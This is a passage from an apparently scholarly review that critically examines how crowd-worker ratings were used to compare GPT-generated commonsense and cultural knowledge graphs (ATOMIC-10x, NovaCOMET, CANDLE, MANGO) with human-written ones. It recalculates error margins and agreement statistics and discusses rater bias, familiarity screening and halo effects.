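West and colleagues picked 100 events from the human-written graph, showed GPT-3 ten at a time and had it continue the list, which produced 165,000 different events. A smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each event and relation. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples. They called the result ATOMIC-10x because it has about ten times as many triples as the human-written graph, which has 609,000 for the same relations.

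GPT-3 had a good deal of human help. The researchers chose the 100 seed events to avoid grammatical and logical errors, and they revised the template for each relation after checking small batches of output. The study therefore compares ordinary crowd writing with the output of a model that imitated hand-picked examples of such writing.

### What the workers did

Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 3,000 generated triples and 1,000 human-written ones. They used the same answer options as Hwang and colleagues, and "always/often" and "sometimes/likely" again counted as acceptance. The majority vote decided, but a triple counted as "no judgement" if any worker chose "too unfamiliar to judge". Workers were told to forgive spelling and grammar mistakes and to judge by likelihood where they could.

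West and colleagues paid workers 17 cents per task and estimated that a task took at most 30 seconds, which comes to about $20 an hour. Each task contained five triples, which leaves six seconds per triple, enough to form a first impression but not to look anything up. The mostly American workers who rated factoids for Gordon and colleagues in 2010 worked at about the same pace.

Workers also needed to have rated knowledge-base triples with high accuracy before. This keeps out careless people, but presumably also favours those whose judgement matched the answers researchers had already treated as correct.

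### Acceptance before and after the critic

Workers accepted 86.8% of the human-written triples and 78.5% of GPT-3's. West and colleagues built their filter, which they called a critic, from RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model than GPT-3. They used 8,000 triples to train the critic and another 2,000 to tune and test it, each labelled by a single worker. Discarding the triples that the critic scored lowest raised the acceptance rate, and stricter cut-offs raised it further.

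| Graph | Triples | Accepted | Difference from human-written, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (ATOMIC 2020, seven relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | −8.3 ± 2.6 points |
| GPT-3, mildest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | +1.6 ± 2.5 points |
| GPT-3, stricter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | +4.7 ± 2.4 points |
| GPT-3, stricter still | 3.0 million | 95.3% | +8.5 ± 2.4 points |
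| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | +9.6 ± 2.4 points |

West and colleagues did not publish margins of error, but they can be calculated from the sample sizes. The mildest filter leaves about 2,400 of the 3,000 rated triples, so the standard error of its 88.4% is about 0.65 points. For the 1,000 human-written triples, it is about 1.07 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.65² + 1.07²), or 1.25 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 points. The difference between the mildly filtered graph and the human-written one falls within that margin. The strictest version's lead over the human-written graph and unfiltered GPT-3's deficit are both too large for sampling error to explain.

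Strict filtering wastes many acceptable triples. The unfiltered graph held roughly 5.1 million of them and the strictest version about 2.4 million, so the critic discarded some 2.7 million acceptable triples to remove 1.1 million that workers would have rejected. This waste is easily affordable when a triple costs a tenth of a cent, but nobody would discard so many human-written triples at six cents each. Being able to filter this strictly may be the most practical advantage of generated knowledge.

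### Did the machine beat people?

The main results compare the best 38% of GPT-3's output with all of the human output. Most of the human-written triples came from the original ATOMIC, which crowd workers had validated, but no critic had removed the weakest ones. In an appendix, West and colleagues tried a critic on the human-written graph. They collected 2,000 ratings for each source, with one worker rating each triple, and trained a separate critic on 1,400 of them. The percentages below are consistent with having been calculated on the 300 triples they set aside for testing.

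| Share of triples kept | Test triples | Human-written, accepted | GPT-3, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 84.0% | 79.3% |
| 80% | 240 | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 180 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 120 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 60 | 90.0% | 98.3% |

The two sources do equally well when the critic keeps 60% or 40% of each graph. GPT-3 does better only when the critic keeps 20%. At that level, annotators accepted 59 of 60 GPT-3 triples and 54 of 60 human-written ones, a gap that could easily be chance. West and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that GPT-3's triples can approach 100% acceptance while other sources level off near 90%. They may be right, but the 100% figure rests on 30 triples. These critics also had far less training data than the main one, so nobody knows how high the human-written graph's acceptance rate could have gone with a well-trained critic.

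The filter is also circular, because the workers who rated the triples it kept were chosen in the same way as those who had trained the critic. The researchers drew the rated triples at random from millions, so they were not just testing the critic on its own training data. But a false belief shared by both groups of workers, like the one about bulls, gets past both the critic and the raters.

Suppose workers judge 100 generated triples. They accept 70 true ones and 8 false ones, and reject 5 true ones and 17 false ones. The acceptance rate is 78%, and 75% of the triples are true. A critic that predicted the workers' judgments perfectly would keep only the 78 accepted triples. The acceptance rate would then be 100%, but only 70 of the 78, or about 90%, would be true. The share of true triples would rise by 15 points, while the acceptance rate would rise by 22. Filtering again with the same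 critic would not remove the 8 false triples. A different kind of judge might reject them, but all the ratings in the study came from one type of worker.

Some of what the critic removed was just bad phrasing. West and colleagues tested a limited version that could examine the event and the inference separately but could not relate them. On a measure of how well a critic ranks good triples above bad ones, random guessing scored 79.3, the limited version 87.1 and the full critic 94.0. About half of the improvement over guessing therefore came from spotting phrases that were odd on their own, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". The full critic could also catch contradictions, such as X being unable to find his shirt and, as a result, wearing a shirt. Both kinds of error are worth removing, but removing odd phrasing can raise a graph's acceptance rate by several points without adding any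 knowledge.

The scale also makes it easy for safe statements to pass. A triple passes if it is sometimes true, or true for some people, so a claim that someone feels happy after a pleasant event is hard to reject. The published figures merge "always/often" with "sometimes/likely", so readers cannot tell whether one source received more of the weaker answer. The results in *STRIVE* (2026) give a reason to merge them. *STRIVE* compared a language model's four-point plausibility grades with the human majority, and they matched for 90% and 93% of sentences at the two ends of the scale but for only 30% and 53% in the two middle grades. Nearly all of the disagreements (94%) were a single step apart. Merging neighbouring options removes many of these disagreements, but it also gives a statement that is only sometimes true the same credit as one that is usually true.

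### The reply on diversity

West and colleagues checked whether their critic kept only similar, "safe" triples. They counted how many triples were "softly unique" by removing inferences until no two for the same event and relation shared much wording. About 68% of the unfiltered GPT-3 graph remained (4.38 of 6.5 million triples). After the strictest filtering, 80% remained (2.0 of 2.5 million), so filtering made the graph proportionally more varied. They found this surprising and suggested that GPT-3's bad triples may follow a few common sentence patterns. In the human-written graph, about 93% remained (0.56 of 0.6 million).

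This answers part of the objection. The GPT-3 graph has more distinct triples because it is much bigger, but the human-written graph has less repetition for its size. The measure also compares only inferences about the same event, so it would miss a stock inference repeated across thousands of different events.

GPT-3 gave stock answers especially when asked how X feels after an event. For this relation, the generated graph has 1.03 million triples but only about 2,000 different answers, while people gave about 12,000 different answers in 62,000 triples. A later count found that 13.5% of the inferences across all seven relations in ATOMIC-10x were distinct, compared with 48.3% in ATOMIC 2020. The second figure is probably somewhat higher because it covers 23 relations.

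West and colleagues offered two more measures. One was a count of "unique words", which was 5.2 million for GPT-3 and 1.5 million for people. For most relations, the published count equals the number of distinct inferences multiplied by their average length. The counts therefore seem to cover every word in those inferences, including repeats, and to mostly reflect the size of the graph.

The other measure was entropy, which is roughly how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It was 7.80 for GPT-3's graph and 1.27 for the human-written one, each measured with a model trained on that graph. The model trained on GPT-3's graph also predicted the human-written triples fairly well, but the model trained on the human-written graph did not predict GPT-3's triples well. This is better evidence of breadth, and it fits with the 165,000 generated events. But nonsense is also hard to predict,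 and the researchers took these measurements before filtering, when workers were still rejecting 18.7% of the triples.

### What the two agreement figures mean

West and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.408 and "90.5% accuracy agreement" for these ratings. They do not define the second figure, which looks far too high given the first, so the explanation that follows is a reconstruction.

Suppose that "accuracy" means how often a single worker agreed with the majority of three. Accuracy is then 100% on triples where all three workers agree and two thirds on triples where they split two to one. An average of 90.5% means that workers split on 28.5% of the triples, because 1 − 0.285/3 = 0.905. Only one of the three pairs of workers agrees on a split triple, so two workers agree with each other on average 81% of the time, or 1 − (2/3 × 0.285).

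Across all 4,000 triples, the acceptance rate was about 80.6%. If individual workers accepted triples at the same rate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.806² + 0.194², or 68.7%. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.687) / (1 − 0.687) = 0.39, close to the published 0.408. If 90.5% were the agreement between pairs of workers, kappa would be about 0.70.

A second pair of figures in the same study matches less closely. West and colleagues report a kappa of 0.471 and accuracy agreement of 88.7% for ratings of triples from six trained and untrained models. With the six models' average acceptance rate of about 75%, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.40, while the alternative reading again gives 0.70, much further from the reported value.

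If the reconstruction is right, the crowd behind the "90.5%" disagreed on more than a quarter of the triples. With these numbers, when one worker rejected a triple, a second worker would have rejected it only about half the time, partly because the acceptance rate was high (the prevalence effect). Each of the critic's 10,000 training labels came from a single worker, so many of its "bad" examples were probably triples that other workers would have accepted.

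### How the human-written graphs had scored

ATOMIC 2020, the human-written graph that GPT-3 was compared with, had scored highest in an earlier comparison by Hwang and colleagues. Workers accepted 91.3% of its triples, 88.6% of ConceptNet's, 88.5% of the original ATOMIC's and 41.7% of those in TransOMCS, which a program had extracted from parsed web text. Kappa was 0.46. The low rate for TransOMCS supports the method, because it shows that workers do reject poor triples in large numbers. By comparison, GPT-3's unfiltered acceptance rate of 78.5% was a large improvement for automatically produced commonsense.

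ATOMIC 2020's lead over the other human-made graphs is less secure. Its published rates for the 23 relations average 91.3% when every relation counts equally, but one relation has 334 triples and another has 165,590. Weighting each relation by its size lowers the average to about 88.3%, about the same as the older graphs' averages.

Hwang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the event and relation from ATOMIC 2020 triples and had it complete them. Workers accepted 73.0% of its completions, compared with 84.5% of those from a far smaller model trained on the human-written graph. Hwang and colleagues took this as evidence that human-written knowledge was still valuable.

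West and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 inputs and found almost the same rate for GPT-3, 73.3%. But when they trained a small model on GPT-3's most strictly filtered triples, workers accepted 87.5% of its completions, compared with 81.5% for a model of the same design trained on the human-written graph, a difference well outside sampling error. Without the critic's filtering, the model trained on GPT-3's triples scored 78.4%, so its advantage again depended on the critic and the same circularity applies.

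### A larger graph without a human benchmark

Two years later, *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) repeated the method with newer OpenAI models. It replaced the fixed relations with free-form questions, such as "What will happen next?", and generated 2.2 million entries for about $400. Workers rated 20,000 entries, including 2,000 from each of the two earlier graphs, on the same scale as before, with one worker per entry. On 200 entries that three workers rated, kappa was 0.317, lower than in 2021. Open questions may be harder to judge consistently than seven fixed relations.

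This time the paper doesn't compare the generated graph's acceptance rate with that of a human-written one. It calls the graph high quality because more than half of the entries passed a filter that kept only those the critic scored as at least 99% likely to be plausible. The critic's own scores are weaker evidence than the 2021 ratings.

Workers did rate the output of models trained on the new graph. On prompts from ATOMIC 2020, the model trained on the whole graph scored 0.847 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the one trained on the filtered half scored 0.848. Flan-T5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 0.757. In 2021, the strictest filter had improved the trained model by nine points. Filtering may have helped less this time because the newer generator made fewer mistakes for a critic to catch. But each score is based on only 100 items, with a margin of error of up to seven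 points either way, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from filtering.

A variant that the researchers steered towards "sometimes/likely" answers did about as well as one steered towards "always/often", or slightly better. West and colleagues suggest that people may find answers that are always true less creative or less appealing, which would mean that workers' ratings depend on more than truth. This is a reasonable guess, but the differences are one point or less, far too small to show it.

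### Side-by-side ratings of newer models

Few recent studies repeat the 2021 design. The closest is *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), which studied what people imply when they ask questions. People and GPT-4o invented situations in which an ordinary question would carry a particular hidden meaning. For "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" used as an insult, one person wrote about a husband asking his wife after a failed home-cooked meal, while GPT-4o wrote about an adult child mocking a parent after seeing a messy dining area.

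Sixteen screened writers wrote 192 situations for 64 combinations of question and intention, spending about two minutes on each. GPT-4o had written situations for the same combinations, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in 2021, when the people and the model wrote about different events.

Separate raters scored both sets on five qualities. The scores largely overlapped on whether a situation made sense, whether it supported the intention and whether it moved the question away from its usual meaning. The human-written situations scored higher on accuracy, which is how likely a reader was to infer the exact implied comment. Scores for leaving the intention unstated were similar on average but varied more among the human-written situations.

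Raters also compared human and generated situations in pairs for novelty. GPT-4o's situations came out as more novel in 37% of the comparisons between groups and the human ones in 22%, with no clear preference in 40%. If those are percentages of the 64 combinations, GPT-4o led by about 24 to 14, a gap that could be due to chance.

On this evidence, language models compare better with people than they did in 2021. GPT-3 needed a critic to match people, while GPT-4o matched them on most qualities and fell behind on one. But the comparison probably favoured GPT-4o, because Arai and Ren took the 64 combinations from a set in which at least four of five readers had agreed on what a generated situation implied. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the study does not show how people compare with the strongest models of late 2026.

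Other studies check generated commonsense without giving raters a human-written set for comparison. For *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote candidate answers to existing commonsense questions. Annotators said whether they believed each answer was correct and whether they thought most others would agree. These questions are clearer than a "sometimes/likely" rating because they separate a rater's own belief from a guess about other people's. But this check cannot show whether people would have written better answers.

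*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) compared model-generated explanations with human-written ones and reports that 70.8% of the generated explanations reached better than moderate agreement with the human ones. Because the human text is the standard, a generated explanation that was better in some new way could score lower for being different.

Acceptance rates may also be getting too high to be useful, since a yes-or-no rating cannot rank models against each other or against people when nearly everything passes. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) reports that annotators found no factual errors in descriptions of basic physical concepts by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, so all three scored 100%. Harder material still leaves some room for comparison. A second author judged 100 of the encyclopedic triples that Hu and colleagues had extracted from GPT-5.1 and found 90% true.

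People's clearest remaining advantage over models is diversity, at least in fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) collected prompts and human-written stories from an online writing forum and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. The human stories were consistently less alike than the generated ones. Raising the randomness of the models' output, or telling the models what to avoid, did little to make their stories more varied. Stories are very different from triples, but GPT-3's 2,000 ways of saying how X feels seem to show the same weakness. Raters who judge one item at a time cannot see it, because each repeated answer may be acceptable on its own.

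Researchers who replace the crowd with a language model risk a more direct version of the critic's circularity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who did not know who had written each story found human and generated stories largely indistinguishable. Their ratings differed significantly on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both differences favoured the generated stories. A language model rating the same stories scored the generated ones significantly higher on all 11.

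## Studies that rate several qualities and screen for familiarity

A single accept-or-reject verdict cannot show whether a true statement is also informative. This matters a great deal for knowledge about cultures. For example, people in China do wear coats in winter, but a reader learns almost nothing about China from that statement. Researchers who study cultural knowledge therefore ask raters several questions about each statement. They must also handle raters who know little about the culture they are judging.

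### Three questions about each statement

Tuan-Phong Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, built CANDLE, a collection of about 60,000 statements about countries, religions and occupations. (This is not the Nguyen who studied common sense with Watts and Whiting.) The team filtered sentences from a large web crawl, grouped those with similar meanings, and had GPT-3 summarize each group in one sentence. The knowledge therefore comes from web pages, although GPT-3 worded it.

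Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each sampled statement from 0 to 2 on three qualities, or rating dimensions. Nguyen (2024), in *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis, gives the exact questions:

- *Plausibility*: "Do you consider the assertion to be true?" The answers were not at all, somewhat, and absolutely.
- *Commonality*: "Have you heard of the assertion before?" The answers were never, once or twice, and many times.
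- *Distinctiveness*: "Does the assertion set the culture apart from others?" The answers were that it applies to many cultures, to several, or to only a few or this one.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-3 write short sentences about each country's notable food, drinks, clothing, rituals and traditions. Workers rated 500 of these sentences and 500 from CANDLE. In a separate round, they rated CANDLE and some older collections on a few large countries.

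| Collection | Countries covered | Plausibility | Commonality | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 196 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CANDLE | 196 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CANDLE | US, China, India, Germany, France | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Quasimodo (extracted from the web) | the same five | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Acharya and colleagues (crowd-written) | US, India | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.25 |

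The workers rated GPT-3 and CANDLE equally plausible, so rating only plausibility would have missed the difference in how informative their statements were. On Chinese clothing, GPT-3 generated statements that people wear coats and scarves in winter and that shoes are important, while CANDLE included statements that brides wear red and mourners wear white.

Nguyen and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison, but a worst case can be estimated. The ratings would be noisiest if every worker had chosen only 0 or 2. In that case, and with the reported kappa of about 0.25 taken as the correlation between two workers, the 95% margin on the difference in distinctiveness would be about 0.09, well below the observed 0.16. The difference in commonality, 0.09, barely exceeds its worst-case margin of 0.08.

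Kappa was 0.26 for plausibility, 0.25 for distinctiveness and 0.13 for commonality. Even careful, honest workers can give opposite answers about commonality, because one may have heard of a custom that the other has not. An average commonality score therefore depends on the workers as much as on the statement.

### Checks that do not need raters

To rate distinctiveness, a worker has to know something about other countries too. Nguyen and colleagues also tested distinctiveness with a guessing game. They took five statements about one aspect of a country, such as its drinks, and hid the country's name. They had GPT-3 guess the country, because the game requires wide knowledge of many cultures. GPT-3 guessed correctly 58.2% of the time from its own statements and 75.4% of the time from CANDLE's.

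The gap was widest for drinks, at 30% with GPT-3's statements and 74% with CANDLE's. For Vietnam, GPT-3 had written that drinking is a way to relax and that beer is the most popular alcohol, and it guessed Germany from these statements. CANDLE's statements mentioned snake wine and beer with ice. For traditions, GPT-3's own statements worked slightly better than CANDLE's, at 84% against 80%.

Part of the overall gap probably comes from how the researchers picked the five statements. They ranked CANDLE's by a score that favours distinctive statements, but ranked GPT-3's by how often it had repeated them, which probably favours generic ones. One of CANDLE's statements about Vietnam even contained a Vietnamese phrase. The game also does not test whether statements are true, since a false stereotype can identify a country as well as a real custom can.

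In a second check, closer to practical use, GPT-3 answered 500 multiple-choice questions from online culture quizzes, either alone or with two relevant statements added to the prompt. It got 77.0% right alone, 75.4% with statements it had written itself, and 81.4% with statements from CANDLE. When asked which colour mourners wear to a Hindu funeral, it chose black on its own and white when given a statement from CANDLE. The difference between the two sources is 30 questions, which suggests that workers' distinctiveness ratings had measured something useful. But quiz writers like distinctive customs, so a different task might show a smaller benefit.

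### MANGO: higher ratings on different questions

In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate MANGO, a collection of 167,000 statements. Their prompts included examples that contrasted two cultures, such as one about a food that is a staple in one region and a side dish in another, which should discourage statements that would fit anywhere.

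Three workers rated each of 300 statements per collection, again from 0 to 2, this time for cultural relevance, avoidance of stereotypes, and linguistic accuracy. MANGO scored 1.53, 1.61 and 1.79, compared with 1.42, 1.54 and 1.67 for CANDLE. The 60,000 statements that GPT-3.5 had repeated most often scored higher still, at 1.59, 1.65 and 1.82. All the leads over CANDLE were statistically significant in an ordinary t-test. However, only 33 workers gave all the ratings, averaging more than 100 statements each. The t-test does not account for this, so the smaller differences are less certain than the test suggests.

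This time, workers rated a generated collection above one taken from the web. But they did not rate distinctiveness, on which GPT-3 had scored lower. "Cultural relevance" here meant whether a statement was plausible as cultural knowledge. The contrasting prompts may well have made the statements more distinctive, but we cannot tell from these ratings.

The higher scores also made no visible difference when GPT-3.5 used the statements to write dialogue. It wrote the next line in 100 conversations between people from different cultures, once with statements from MANGO in its prompt and once with statements from CANDLE. Raters preferred the overall quality of the MANGO version in 46.0% of their judgements and that of the CANDLE version in another 46.0%. The raters could detect some differences, since they judged replies written with MANGO statements better than replies written with no added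 statements. However, 100 conversations are too few to rule out a small advantage for MANGO over CANDLE.

### Native raters in five countries

Tonga and colleagues had two native speakers per country judge GPT-4o's triples. The raters answered yes or no to whether a triple was correct, whether it was culturally relevant, and whether a whole chain of triples was coherent. "Cultural relevance" here meant that a triple was specific to the country, which is closer to CANDLE's distinctiveness than to MANGO's cultural relevance, so Tonga's and MANGO's cultural relevance scores are not comparable.

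GPT-4o wrote about each country in English and, except for England, in the local language too.

| Country | Language of the triples | Triples rated | Correct | Culturally relevant | Coherent chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 396 | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| China | English | 335 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| China | Chinese | 297 | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Egypt | English | 393 | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% |
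| Egypt | Arabic | 276 | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% |
| Japan | English | 451 | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% |
| Japan | Japanese | 220 | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia | English | 355 | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 220 | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% |

Correctness varies fairly little across the table, but cultural relevance ranges from 13.4% to 80.8%.

Two raters are enough to support some of these results. Each percentage is the average of the two. An average of 13.4% means that neither Egyptian rater found more than 26.8% of the Arabic triples relevant, since the other cannot have rated fewer than 0% relevant. By the same reasoning, neither found fewer than 65.6% correct. Each rater therefore found at least 38 percentage points more triples correct than relevant, so the gap does not depend on one unusual rater.

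Comparisons between countries are much weaker, because a different pair of annotators judged each country. China's triples may look more relevant than England's because GPT-4o generated more specific customs for China, because the English annotators were stricter, or because many English customs have spread abroad. Comparisons between two languages for the same country largely avoid this problem if the same pair judged both. Egypt's fall from 56.9% to 13.4% is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Indonesia's 40.0% and 42.1% are effectively the same, since the margin of error on the difference is at least eight points.

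Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge better in English than in local languages. English scored higher in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four for correctness. The evidence on coherence is weaker, because it comes from about 50 chains per set, and the local-language chains scored higher for Japan and Indonesia.

Two raters also cannot settle a disagreement, and their answers alone don't show which of them is unusual. The five hidden control items help only with carelessness, since a careful rater with an odd idea of what counts as "specific to Egypt" could pass every time. If each item had a single yes-or-no answer, someone answering at random would still get four or more right about 19% of the time.

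Agreement can also vary widely between qualities. When two Egyptians scored English-language stories for the same study, their scores correlated at 0.9 for cultural relevance and 0.0 for fluency. A single agreement figure for all the qualities would not have shown this difference.

### What happens to statements the raters do not know

A familiarity screen is any rule that keeps raters from judging things they do not know, or that records when they do. Some screens change the sample of statements, which can raise the measured quality even if the knowledge has not improved.

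Suppose 60% of a model's statements are about well-known things, and 90% of those are true. The other 40% are about obscure things, and 60% of those are true. The model's precision, the share of all its statements that are true, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 78%. If raters skip every obscure statement and receive a well-known one instead, they will measure a precision of 90%, even though they judge every statement correctly.

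Skipping can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model writes the same mix of well-known and obscure statements, but 95% of the well-known ones and only 40% of the obscure ones are true. Its real precision is 73%, below the first model's 78%. With skipping, it scores 95% and the first model scores 90%. Language models probably make more mistakes about obscure matters, because their training data contain less about them. Skipping would then hide the errors that are most important to find.

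Skipping and replacing ensures that every statement in the final sample gets an informed judgement. It suits studies that are only about familiar things. The NOVA norms, a table of properties of everyday concepts, also have a skip rule. For a claim about a whole knowledge base, researchers should keep the skipped statements and have people who know the subject check a random sample of them. In the example, about 60 of 100 sampled skipped statements would be true. Combining that rate with the 90% for the rest brings the estimate back to 78%, and the sampling adds an error of only about four points either way.

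An opt-out answer, such as "too unfamiliar to judge" on ATOMIC 2020's scale, is simpler. It costs almost nothing, and the statement stays on record as unjudged. But workers may use it to finish faster, or avoid it for fear that researchers will reject their work. Measured precision also depends heavily on how researchers count these answers. If raters opt out on every obscure statement in the example, precision is 90% when researchers exclude those statements and 54% when they count them as failures. Reporting unjudged statements separately, as Hwang and colleagues did, at least lets readers see how many there are.

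Asking raters to look things up keeps obscure statements in the sample. It can also correct beliefs that many raters share, such as the one about bulls and the colour red, which none of the other screens is designed to do. The instructions for both CANDLE and MANGO told workers to search the web when they were unfamiliar with a statement or culture. MANGO's workers had little time to do so, because the researchers allowed an estimated 90 seconds for five statements, or 18 seconds to read each one, answer three questions and do any searching. Web searches may also lead back to the pages CANDLE took its statements from, so an error copied from those pages would look confirmed.

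Researchers can require annotators to look things up. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had American workers judge statements by politicians and give a web address as evidence for each judgment. They supplied a search engine that left out the sites with the experts' verdicts. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, and their agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.07 and 0.13). But when the researchers averaged the ten answers and reduced the experts' six categories to two, the averages clearly separated true statements from false ones. Searching for evidence did not make individual workers reliable, so this method still needs many raters per statement.

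Looking things up also helps with some ratings more than others. In Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, a language model wrote wrong answers to quiz questions and ranked them by how convincing they were. New York, for example, is a more convincing wrong answer for the capital of the United States than Memphis. Six people compared pairs of wrong answers, with instructions to research any they did not know. The model's choice matched the human majority in 79.2% of pairs overall, from 87% for easy items to 69% for hard ones. Research helps a rater judge whether an answer is true, but it may distort their judgement of how convincing the answer seems to someone who does not know the correct one. It would invalidate a commonality rating, because a worker who had never heard of a custom would have heard of it after looking it up.

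Another option is to recruit raters by background. Tonga and colleagues required native speakers who had lived in the country for at least ten years and whose parents were natives living there. Such raters can often judge a local custom without searching, and outsiders' stereotypes are less likely to mislead them. They are also harder to find, which is one reason studies of this kind have so few raters. All ten raters in this study had university degrees, so they may know little about how poorer or rural people in their country live. Judging distinctiveness also requires knowledge of other countries. An Egyptian may know that a wedding custom is common in Egypt without knowing whether Moroccans share it.

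Finally, researchers can let everyone rate, record how familiar they are with the subject, and adjust the results. This also shows how often raters don't know the subject. Workers rating the statements in the MANGO study reported being very familiar with the cultures 41.8% of the time, somewhat familiar 37.4% and not familiar 20.8%. Researchers can then compare familiar and unfamiliar raters on the same statements, and give familiar raters more weight if the two groups differ. Nguyen and colleagues published only the combined scores, so readers cannot make this comparison, and they warn that reported familiarity does not guarantee good ratings. For example, someone who knows India well may know nothing about a particular Indian festival.

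CANDLE's commonality question avoids that last problem because it is about the statement itself. Researchers could use it to report plausibility separately for statements that workers had and had not heard before. They would have to interpret the result carefully, since people tend to find a claim more believable just because they have heard it before.

### When the raters' location looks like quality

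In the CANDLE study, the collection by Acharya and colleagues received the highest commonality score, 1.22 against CANDLE's 1.15. It has only 225 statements, all about the United States and India. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most Mechanical Turk workers come from those two countries, and that the collection covers familiar occasions such as birthdays and weddings. Its score therefore reflects who the raters were more than the quality of the collection. Workers in Egypt and Japan might well have given CANDLE the higher score.

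Ratings of truth may be affected in the same way. CANDLE scored 1.50 for plausibility on the five large countries but 1.25 on all 196. Workers may have doubted true statements about places they did not know, or CANDLE may contain more errors about small countries because there is less web text about them. Another sample, drawn from all the places in CANDLE, including US states and world regions, scored 1.52. The samples also differed in other ways, and these averages cannot distinguish between the explanations.

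Suppose that workers accept 95% of true statements about countries they know and 70% of true statements about other countries, because unfamiliar customs sound wrong to them. A collection of entirely true statements would score 95% if it covered only familiar countries, but 82.5% if half its statements were about unfamiliar ones. A model could therefore gain 12.5 points by writing only about countries the workers know. Unfamiliarity can also raise ratings, as when workers accept a stereotype that people in the country would reject.

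For a fair comparison, researchers should rate the same mix of countries from each collection and publish the scores by country. Nguyen and colleagues did the first for most of their comparisons, but Acharya and colleagues' collection covered only two of the five countries, the United States and India. Using only CANDLE's statements about those two countries would have made that comparison fairer.

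### Ratings that depend on one another

Rating a statement on several qualities gives more information than a single rating only if raters judge each quality separately. In a *halo effect*, a rater's overall impression influences every answer, so a clumsy sentence seems less true or a false one seems badly written.

The MANGO ratings are consistent with a halo effect. The five sets of statements ranked in the same order on cultural relevance, avoidance of stereotypes and linguistic accuracy. Workers gave Quasimodo 1.12 for linguistic accuracy and MANGO 1.79, even though GPT-3.5 had written the sentences in MANGO and had also turned Quasimodo's triples into sentences. It probably did not write much worse grammar for one than for the other. The workers may have marked down Quasimodo's language because its content was poor. But the question also covered whether a sentence was meaningful, so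 the low score could come partly or entirely from grammatical sentences that made no sense.

The CANDLE ratings look less affected. The crowd-written collection scored highest in the table on commonality and lowest on distinctiveness, which would be unlikely if workers were giving each statement one overall mark. Tonga and colleagues' raters also clearly separated correctness from relevance.

Researchers can test for a halo effect by checking whether one worker's plausibility rating predicts that same worker's grammar rating better than it predicts another worker's grammar rating of the same sentence. Any real link between truth and grammar would appear in both cases, while a halo effect would strengthen only the first. Researchers can also prevent the effect by assigning the plausibility and grammar questions to different workers, but this costs more.

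A *gated question* deliberately makes one rating depend on another. Workers in the CANDLE study rated a statement's distinctiveness only if they had found it at least somewhat plausible. This is sensible, because it is odd to ask whether a false custom sets a country apart. But the published figures suggest that implausible statements were then counted as not distinctive. For places, 84.0% of ratings were at least "somewhat" plausible and 61.3% were at least "somewhat" distinctive. Among the ratings that passed the gate, 73% (61.3 / 84.0) were at least "somewhat" distinctive.

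A collection with many false statements therefore scores lower on the other qualities as well as on plausibility. Quasimodo's average plausibility of 0.68 means that between 34% and 68% of its ratings passed the plausibility gate, depending on how many were 1 and how many were 2. Its average distinctiveness, 0.31 across all ratings, rises to between 0.46 and 0.91 among those that passed. The same calculation for CANDLE on the five countries gives between 1.03 and 1.37. CANDLE still leads, but by about 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the published lead of 0.72 may mostly reflect the difference in plausibility. The comparison between CANDLE and GPT-3 is safer because their average plausibility was almost the same.

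Asking about distinctiveness only after a worker has rated a statement plausible may also penalise the most distinctive customs. A worker who has never heard of snake wine may judge it implausible and never be asked how distinctive it is. Researchers can limit this problem by publishing the share of statements rated plausible along with the distinctiveness score for those statements.

### The choice of scale

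A score from 0 to 2 gives more detail than a yes or no, but much of that detail is lost in an average. An average of 1.0 could mean that everyone answered "somewhat" (1), or that half answered "absolutely" (2) and half "not at all" (0). For CANDLE's statements about places, the share of each answer can be calculated. The average plausibility was 1.52, and 84% of ratings were 1 or 2. The average equals the share of ratings that were at least 1 plus the share that were 2, so 68% were "absolutely", 16% "somewhat" and 16% "not at all". The acceptance rate is 84% if "somewhat" counts as acceptance and 68% if it does not.

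Adding points to the scale does not seem to help much. Roitero and colleagues had workers judge the same political statements on scales with three, six and 101 levels. The match with expert verdicts was similar on all three scales, and agreement among workers was poor on each. The longest scale was also harder to use, with 22% of workers failing the quality checks compared with 12% on the shortest. Workers using it also favoured round numbers, and 35% of their scores were multiples of ten.

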